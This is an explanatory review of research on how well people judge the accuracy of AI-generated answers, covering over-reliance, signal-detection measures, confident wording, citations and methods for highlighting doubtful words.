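# Can people judge the accuracy of AI-generated text they do not fully understand?

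## What does it mean to judge a text you cannot check?

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. People ask them medical, legal and scientific questions, often ones they could not have answered themselves. They then have to accept or reject a statement without knowing whether it is true. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study how people make that decision, and whether on-screen aids such as highlighted words, confidence scores, explanations and links to sources help them decide better.

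Google places an AI-written summary above many of its search results. The Guardian ran a range of health searches and sent the summaries to charities and medical experts for review. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect", Search Engine Journal reported. According to The Express Tribune, she said patients who followed the advice might not take in enough calories and might then be unable to tolerate treatment or life-saving surgery. Google replied that many of The Guardian's examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual and helpful.

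Google's reply may well be correct, but it would not help the patient much. Advice to cut down on fat sounds like ordinary health advice, and a patient has no obvious reason to question that sentence more than the next one. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reported that people who did not know the source of a medical answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The problem is hard to measure outside the laboratory. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the company's own platform. Most of what researchers know about readers' judgement therefore comes from experiments.

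### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program running the model picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers shape these probabilities by training the model, first on a very large amount of existing text and then on answers that people or automatic graders have scored.

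Training makes true statements more likely, because much of the training text is true and graders reward correct answers. But no step in the generation process checks whether the finished sentence is true. "Avoid high-fat foods" and "eat high-fat foods" differ by one word, and a model can write either equally fluently. Many products, including Google's summaries, first fetch web pages and add them to the model's input. This gives the model better material, but the page may be wrong or the model may misstate it.

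Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Clumsy writing is sometimes a hint that a human author's knowledge is shaky, but readers of AI-generated text mostly don't have that hint.

### Three routes to a judgement

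A reader can judge a text's accuracy in three ways. The first is to use their own knowledge, as a dietitian who works with cancer patients would in spotting the error at once. The second is to check an outside source, such as by calling the clinic or looking at the charity's website. A reader who can do neither relies on cues in the text or the interface, such as how sure the wording sounds, whether there are citations, whether the reasoning looks orderly, and whether any phrase is marked as doubtful.

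The routes overlap in practice. A citation is a cue when the reader only notices it, but opening it starts an outside check. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it, and relying on it. A reader can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. People seldom begin these steps unprompted, since in ordinary cooperative conversation they rarely ask whether what they have just heard is true.

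Readers who "cannot check" a text may lack the knowledge and tools to do so, or they may be able to check it only by spending as long as the work would have taken without the model. Experimenters who want to measure how well people judge from cues alone have to keep them from relying on knowledge or tools. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this by giving high-school graduates problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, which they could follow but mostly not solve. If people can solve a problem themselves, they can ignore the explanation beside the answer, and the experimenters learn little about its effect.

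### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is what a reader feels or says about a system, while reliance is what the reader does with a particular output, either accepting or rejecting it. The two can easily differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

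An output is right or wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, as the patient who cuts out fat does. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output. It gets less attention, but a patient who ignores a correct warning about a drug can be harmed just as much.

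In many experiments, people give their own answer first, then see the AI's answer and can change theirs. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. It lets researchers distinguish people who took good advice from people who already agreed with it. They can then measure how often people with a wrong first answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people with a right first answer keep it when the AI's is wrong. When a reader has no first answer to give, researchers can measure only the four outcomes above.

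Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Good calibration does not by itself help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right nine times in ten and labels every answer "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers carry the same label.

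### Sensitivity, leaning and false trust

A reader can accept more right answers by accepting more answers overall, without being better at telling right from wrong. To distinguish the two, researchers use signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people detect something from how readily they report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for people who have to catch the errors of AI systems.

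Suppose a reader places every answer on a scale from dubious to convincing. Right answers land a little higher on average than wrong ones, but each kind spreads out in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reader accepts any answer above a certain cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the curves, and leaning is the position of the cut-off. An aid on the screen might move the curves further apart, or it might only shift the cut-off.

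Neither curve is visible, but the experimenter can work back to both quantities from two observed rates. Let H be the share of right answers that the reader accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and leaning, which the theory calls the criterion c, is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives both formulas in their standard form, which assumes the two curves are equally wide. A d′ of zero means the reader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to AI advice and states that c is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to reject.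 If one instead treats the error as the thing to detect, d′ stays the same and c changes sign. The paper counts only the cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, so its values are not directly comparable with those from studies that count every answer.

False trust, the third measure, looks at the accepted pile and asks how much of it is bad. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of wrong answers among those the reader judged correct. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

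false trust = (1 − p) × F ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Only the formula for false trust includes p, so false trust describes the reader and the model together, while sensitivity and leaning describe the reader.

### One reader, two models

A hypothetical reader accepts 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. Since z(75%) is 0.674 and z(55%) is 0.126, d′ is about 0.55, which means the reader has some discernment, and c is about −0.40, which means the reader leans towards accepting. In a test with one right and one wrong answer side by side, a d′ of 0.55 would correspond to picking the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

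Suppose this reader goes through 2,000 answers from a model that is right half the time and 2,000 from one that is right 95% of the time.

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 750 of 1,000 | 1,425 of 1,900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 550 of 1,000 | 55 of 100 |
| False trust | 550 of 1,300, or 42% | 55 of 1,480, or 3.7% |
| Agreement with the model | 65% | 74% |
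| Correct judgements overall | 60% | 73.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

False trust falls from 42% to 3.7% because the model is more accurate, not because the reader has become better at spotting errors. The reader still misses 55% of them. In the second column, the reader also rejects 475 good answers while catching 45 errors. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how much harm an error would do, and the harm to the patient may be serious.

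Overall accuracy, the share of correct judgements, understates this reader's ability. Someone who accepted all 2,000 of the better model's answers without reading them would catch no errors but still score 95%, while the reader who tries to tell right answers from wrong ones scores 73.5%.

Overall accuracy can also mislead about whether an aid helps. An explanation panel might make our reader more willing to accept everything, raising acceptance to 85% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. Sensitivity hardly changes (d′ is 0.54). With the model that is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 73.5% to about 82%, so the panel looks like a success, even though the reader now misses 69 of every 100 errors instead of 55. With the model that is right half the time, the same panel lowers overall accuracy from 60% to 58% and looks like a mild failure. Berger and colleagues show that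 leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but a greater willingness to accept answers is different from a better ability to tell right from wrong, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two.

Agreement rates are even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. With that same agreement rate, their final decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% correct, if they override only right recommendations, to 100% correct, if they override only wrong ones. Trust ratings, which the explanation panel above might well raise, have the further weakness that they usually concern the system as a whole, so they cannot show which answers the person accepted.

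These measures are nonetheless common. Raees and Papangelis chose their 22 studies because each had some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Even so, 16 of the studies reported overall decision accuracy and eight reported agreement rates. Thirteen measured over-reliance separately, and only eight did so for under-reliance.

### Why experiments use unreliable models

The invented example also explains why the AI in this research is often surprisingly inaccurate. Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight answers, four of which were wrong. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 77% of the time overall, with a range from 52% to 87%. When Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a model extract facts from three articles, they found all fifteen of its answers accurate, so they had it write plausible false ones until about 30% of what participants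 saw was wrong.

Everyday error rates are probably lower, though good figures are scarce. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that about one claim in nine had no support in the sources the summary cited (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*). Unsupported claims can still be true, so this is at best a rough guide to the error rate.

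Studies use inaccurate models partly to collect enough judgements of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each condition judge eight answers each, which gave 200 judgements per condition, 100 of them about wrong answers. If the model had been right 95% of the time, only ten would have been about wrong answers, far too few to compare one kind of explanation with another. Palod and colleagues add that with a near-perfect model, people who accept every answer are right most of the time, so every aid seems to work.

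So a false-trust figure of 40% from an experiment doesn't predict the figure for everyday use of a good model. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more useful outside the experiment, because anyone can put them into the formula with a more realistic p. But these rates may also change. Someone who has seen forty good answers in a row has much less reason to be on guard than someone who is paid to find errors and meets one in every second answer, and may therefore miss more of the errors that remain.

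## What do readers go by when they cannot check an answer?

A reader who cannot check an answer can still go by the question, the answer and the style of the writing. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most of the ChatGPT users interviewed said they could generally tell whether an answer was accurate, especially on a familiar subject, and one said that errors sometimes came with odd phrasing. But people only know about the errors they caught, so they probably overestimate their skill. Experimenters who know which answers are wrong can measure that skill properly.

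### Judging from an ordinary explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study, published in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025), had 301 participants in the United States, who each judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read each answer with an ordinary explanation by the model, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

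The readers never saw the model's own confidence. For exam questions, the researchers measured this as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then compared the two kinds of confidence on calibration error and AUC. To calculate calibration error, they grouped judgements into bands by stated confidence and measured the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgements. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It therefore measures sensitivity when people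 give ratings instead of accepting or rejecting answers.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
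| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers did only a little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59. If the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, as in signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.33, compared with 0.55 for the hypothetical reader in the previous section and about 1 for the model's own confidence. The model's internal probabilities held a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

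Readers also overestimated the models, though the choice of questions accounts for some of that. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started from, but on only 63% of those they used. A participant who expected the model to do as well as usual would have been overconfident here even without misreading anything. This problem affects the AUC figures less, because they depend on how readers ranked the answers and not on how high the ratings were overall.

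### Length and polish

In a second experiment, with the other 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest explanations had about nine words and no reasoning, as in "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Every question appeared about equally often in each style, so neither length nor stated confidence indicated whether the answer was right.

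Readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations, but the extra hundred words did not appear to help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC, a measure of that ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, and the data favoured no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly and using length as a sign of quality.

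Voters on public comparison sites also tend to prefer longer answers. They see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and researchers estimate how much each feature of an answer improves its chances of winning. *SciArena* (2025) reports a coefficient for length of 0.33 on Search Arena (for models that search the web), 0.25 on Chatbot Arena (a general site), and 0.14 on SciArena itself (for questions about scientific literature). This may partly reflect a liking for detail, since a voter can prefer the fuller answer without thinking it more likely to be true.

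Fluency and formal tone are harder to study, because nearly everything a current model writes has both. Most of the evidence is observational. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, examined how three evaluators scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat over three rounds of questions. The evaluators tended to reward dense, well-organised answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. When asked to plan a mid-May trip to Japan for someone who hoped to see the cherry blossom, LeChat recommended three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced material, and often treated extra detail as a merit.

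The three evaluators also missed errors when they were asked to look for them. For the third round, the researchers wrote questions about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. In the earlier rounds, they answered separate questions about correctness, relevance, depth and other qualities, but did not keep these qualities distinct in their scores. Their comments about correctness were often about depth, and their scores seemed to follow an overall impression of the answer.

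Three evaluators, all members of the research team, are far too few to show how common this is. But they were academics who knew the purpose of the exercise, and there is little reason to expect ordinary readers in a hurry to be more careful.

### Confident wording

Stated confidence had a large effect on readers' ratings in the nine-style experiment. For every model, readers rated "I am sure" highest, then "I am somewhat sure", then "I am not sure". But confident wording is often only weakly connected to accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer exam questions in five languages and add a phrase expressing how certain they were. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, meaning close to "I am 100% sure". Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate whatever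 the wording. Averaged over the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of the smaller Llama model's.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities warrant. People who rate answers during training may prefer detailed, confident ones, and training then makes such answers more likely. Another possible reason is that the model writes one token at a time, so once it has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

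Rathi and colleagues tested how the wording of a reply affects whether people rely on it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. When the opening was confidently worded, they relied on the reply 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

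A high reliance rate does no harm if strongly worded answers are always right, so Rathi and colleagues multiply it by the rate of overconfident errors:

risk = share of strongly worded answers people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, about 7.5% of strongly worded answers (66.3% × 11.3%) would be wrong and readers would rely on them anyway. In Japanese the figure is 11.7%, since both factors are higher, and for the smaller Llama model in Japanese it reaches 55%. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, which weakens the protection hedging gives them. This is presumably because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and so a weaker sign of doubt.

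The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants in this experiment could hardly do otherwise, because they never saw the answer itself. Readers who see the whole answer may reject some of the errors, which would make the true risk lower. Reliance was also measured on geography trivia, while errors were measured on exam questions. The result covers only strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's output in English even with a prompt that asked for expressions of certainty. Plain statements such as "The answer is..." may matter more in practice. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on these even more than on strongly worded ones, so readers can assume certainty that the model didn't express.

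Readers respond to stated confidence, so they might judge better if it were accurate. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements from the nine-style data in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's probability was 65% or less and "sure" when it was above 75%. In the remaining judgements, AUC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models, as the table shows.

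No participant actually used a system that worked this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The gain does not depend entirely on that choice, however. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their ordinary explanations, gave AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. (A later section deals with deliberately hedged wording in real use.)

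Even if a model's wording matched its confidence perfectly, readers would still be confident in many wrong answers, because the model's confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects results from earlier work and finds that models' confidence signals mostly reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 at this task on realistic factual questions. It gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of its correct answers.

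### Citations that nobody opens

Citations may reassure even readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had no citations, one or five, shown as small bracketed numerals that displayed the web address when hovered over. Some people got links from a search for the answer, while others got random links left over from earlier participants' questions.

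The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* gives average trust ratings of 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust, but four more had no detectable further effect. Participants hovered over a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. When they did, they tended to trust the answer less, probably because they were checking answers they already doubted.

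According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, trust was 0.39 points higher on a ten-point scale when answers had citations, but 0.27 points of that gain disappeared when the citations were random. The remaining gain is about 0.13 points, and with standard errors of around 0.09 on each estimate, it could easily be zero. The 0.27-point drop is also hard to explain, because a citation numeral looks the same whatever it links to until someone hovers over it, and people hovered too seldom for irrelevant links to have lowered the average by that much. The people who got random links may have been slightly less trusting to begin with.

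Better evidence comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when these references were incorrect or hallucinated, and people who trusted the results more spent less time evaluating them. Both experiments measured trust but did not test whether people accepted particular wrong answers.

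When people voted between two answers side by side in *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations improved an answer's chances almost as much as citations that supported the claim beside them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for AI-assisted research, likewise found that literature reviews with more citations consistently scored higher, often ahead of more selective ones that discussed fewer works in greater depth.

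SciArena's users were more discerning, and clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total, and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement between voters, since people who vote on research answers may know the literature. Anyone can also see a mismatch with the reference list without leaving the page. It is much harder to see whether a cited page supports the sentence, and on Search Arena that support made almost no difference to votes.

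### What over-reliance looks like on screen

Ratings and votes show what people decided but not how they decided it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. The participants ranked items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

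The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches with a clustering program, and kept the groups whose average over-reliance held up in data they had set aside. Of 154 groups, 54 passed, and 18 of these went with clearly high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns:

- **Copying and pasting.** When planning the trip, people who over-relied pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
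- **Reading the task first.** Scrolling slowly through the task page at the start appeared in groups with low over-reliance and never in those with high over-reliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, some people switched to the chatbot's page and back for every item, up to four times in ten seconds. People who over-relied less read its answer and then finished the ranking alone.
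- **Coarse editing.** People who over-relied scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and moved large blocks of text, while others changed particular words.
- **Hesitating and then accepting.** Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, went back to the chatbot to type and retype a question, and ended up with its wrong ranking.

Copying large blocks of text is a fairly obvious warning sign. The hesitation is more surprising, because these people had noticed that something might be wrong. One question from this group was "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to an answer that ranks matches as vital. But they put their objections to the chatbot, which could not settle them because it had instructions to defend the planted error. One participant who had disagreed with it reported that "it convinced me".

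These patterns are correlations, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so people may have pasted some of the text to save time. In the summary and the trip plan, the score counted only the errors that remained. Someone who cut much of the chatbot's text, good and bad, would have looked careful on this measure, so it cannot distinguish people who were better at spotting errors from people who were more sceptical overall.

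### Do readers have any ability of their own?

Readers without expertise still do somewhat better than guessing. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, their AUC with ordinary explanations was above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, for all three models. After rating the model's answer to each exam question, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. They were somewhat more likely to override the model when it was wrong. It was right on about half of all the questions, but on only 39% of those where they overrode it.

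The explanations seem to have done little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the nine-style experiment, people did this about as well with nine words and no reasoning as with a long explanation. The wording was designed to be uninformative, so any useful clues must have come from the question and the answer. Partial knowledge is one likely source. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without specialised knowledge scored 35% on similar four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Someone who knows a little can find an answer implausible without knowing the correct one. Readers may also have recognised which questions were hard and expected the model to fail on those. The experiment does not separate these two possibilities.

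Readers can sometimes spot an error from the text alone. For example, one of GPT-3.5's short explanations began by discussing answer A and ended by declaring D correct, which a reader can notice without knowing any physics. Inconsistencies like this come up again in the section on explanations.

People who felt knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging answers on it. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to score above 50% on a topic with those who expected to score lower. For GPT-3.5's answers, the AUCs were 0.60 and 0.58, with no good evidence of a real difference. This casts some doubt on the interviewees who said they could spot errors on familiar subjects, but it does not refute them, because few participants were likely to be experts in the exam topics, and specialists may do far better.

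Readers' remaining ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is small. With a d′ of 0.33, a reader who accepts 75% of right answers will also accept about 63% of wrong ones. When participants overrode the model, their own choices were correct 33% of the time, but they would have scored 39% by keeping the model's answers. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people better at recognising which answers to doubt, but their own answers were no more accurate because they still did not know what to replace the doubtful ones with.

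## How does software decide which words to highlight as doubtful?

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. Uncertainty highlighting is meant to show readers this kind of information by colouring the words or phrases that a program scores as doubtful. The program can base its score on the probability the model gave each word, the model's stated confidence, agreement among several answers, the model's internal activity, or a search for supporting documents, which is the only one of these methods that compares the text with anything outside the model.

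### The probability of each word

Since a model computes token probabilities anyway, a program can colour the improbable words at almost no extra cost. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did this for answers to medical questions. They ignored punctuation and gave every other word a score:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

Suppose a word has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. The exponential of −0.341 is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 0.29. Multiplying the probabilities instead would give 0.36, and an uncertainty of 0.64. Averaging the logarithms stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens.

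The 0.29 describes the model's choice of word, given the question and everything it has written so far. It does not mean that the statement has a 29% chance of being false. If a model gives "doctor" and "physician" a probability of 0.48 each, whichever one it writes gets an uncertainty of 0.52, even though both are right. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPANUQ* that specific dates, proper nouns and technical terms often look doubtful for a similar reason. For example, "born in 1879 in Ulm" is an improbable string of words, although it is true of Einstein.

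Leaving a wrong word unmarked is more dangerous than highlighting a correct one. If a model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.99, the date gets an uncertainty of 0.01 and stays unmarked. An early error can also cause later ones to go unmarked. Once the model has written the wrong person's name, it may give that person's birthplace a high probability.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) measured how many invented names, dates and citations a score based on token probabilities can catch. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones, the score caught 30% and 36% of the invented ones in long answers by two Llama models. In short trivia answers it caught 50% and 75%, probably because a short answer can be worded in fewer ways. Outside developers can't always use this method, because companies often restrict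 access to their models' token probabilities.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Developers can prompt any model to output a confidence score from 0 to 100. To get highlights, they request a separate score for each statement or reasoning step. The model generates these scores as text, so they may not match the probabilities it computed for the words in its answer.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Their confidence was too low on easy questions and most excessive on hard ones. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, stated confidence averaged 34%, while the true chance of being right was under 10%. Overconfidence on hard questions is unfortunate because readers are most likely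 to need help with those.

A more recent model was far more overconfident on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry conjectures for which it forecast at least a 50% chance of success. On the 87 that counted, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Although badly calibrated, the forecasts had some sensitivity, ranking the conjectures better than chance with an AUC of 0.71. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas highlighting requires ratings of finished statements. Highlights based on similar numbers could still put the darkest colour in roughly the right places, although the percentages would be badly wrong.

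The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran a chart-reading test for the company Toryx. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on other kinds of question, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best calibration score. It scored about as well as a human volunteer, while five of the models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

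### Comparing several answers

A program can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. The program groups the ones that mean the same thing and computes the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of the probability that falls in each group. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" as an example of two answers that go into one group. If all ten answers say Paris, the entropy is 0. If the ten answers count equally and six name one city, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is about 0.90.

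Grouping answers by meaning largely solves the problem with synonyms, since "doctor" and "physician" count as agreement. But the software has to generate ten answers instead of one and compare them. Semantic entropy also gives one score for the whole answer, so a program that highlights phrases has to check each claim separately against the other answers.

A model can also give the same false answer consistently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered each question ten times, about 12% of its false answers were identical every time. Those answers have an entropy of 0, so entropy cannot distinguish them from correct answers that are just as consistent. The share may be different for current models, but sampling more answers would do little to catch errors of this kind.

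### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model works, it represents each token as a long list of numbers (5,120 of them in the open model Qwen3-14B) and recomputes the list in each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the token belongs to an error. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the formula

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers for one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers find w and b by fitting the formula to text in which someone has already marked the errors.

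Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a large collection of answers and mark whether it found support. They then fitted the probes to about 25,000 labelled answers. The probes score how doubtful each token is, and each item gets the highest score among its tokens, because an error can be in a single token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

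With the threshold again set to flag 10% of genuine items, the best probes, which also add small adjustable parts to the model itself, caught about 70% of the invented items in long answers. That was roughly twice as many as token probabilities caught. Plain linear probes caught around 60%. The best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with about 0.59 for readers in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the texts and tasks were different, but this kind of software can evidently detect a lot that readers miss.

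How much a reader should trust a highlight depends on how common errors are. Suppose an AI service produces 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them invented. A probe that flags 70% of invented items and 10% of genuine ones would highlight 70 invented items and 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its highlights would be false alarms, and 30 invented items would stay unmarked. If only 20 of the 1,000 were invented, it would highlight 14 of them and 98 genuine items, so only one highlight in eight would be correct. As models become more accurate, a larger share of the same probe's highlights will be false alarms.

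Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. When they had a model decline to answer whenever the probe's score was too high, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. The probes also miss many errors that wrongly connect real people or things, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong scientist.

Later detectors have similar trade-offs. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports catching 68% of the tokens in invented names and similar items, with 72% of its flags correct. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compares detectors on the harder problem of finding the exact token where an error begins. Such tokens made up only 0.5% to 2.4% of the text in its test sets. The detectors had high AUCs of about 0.90 to 0.93, but only about a third of their flags were correct when averaged over possible thresholds.

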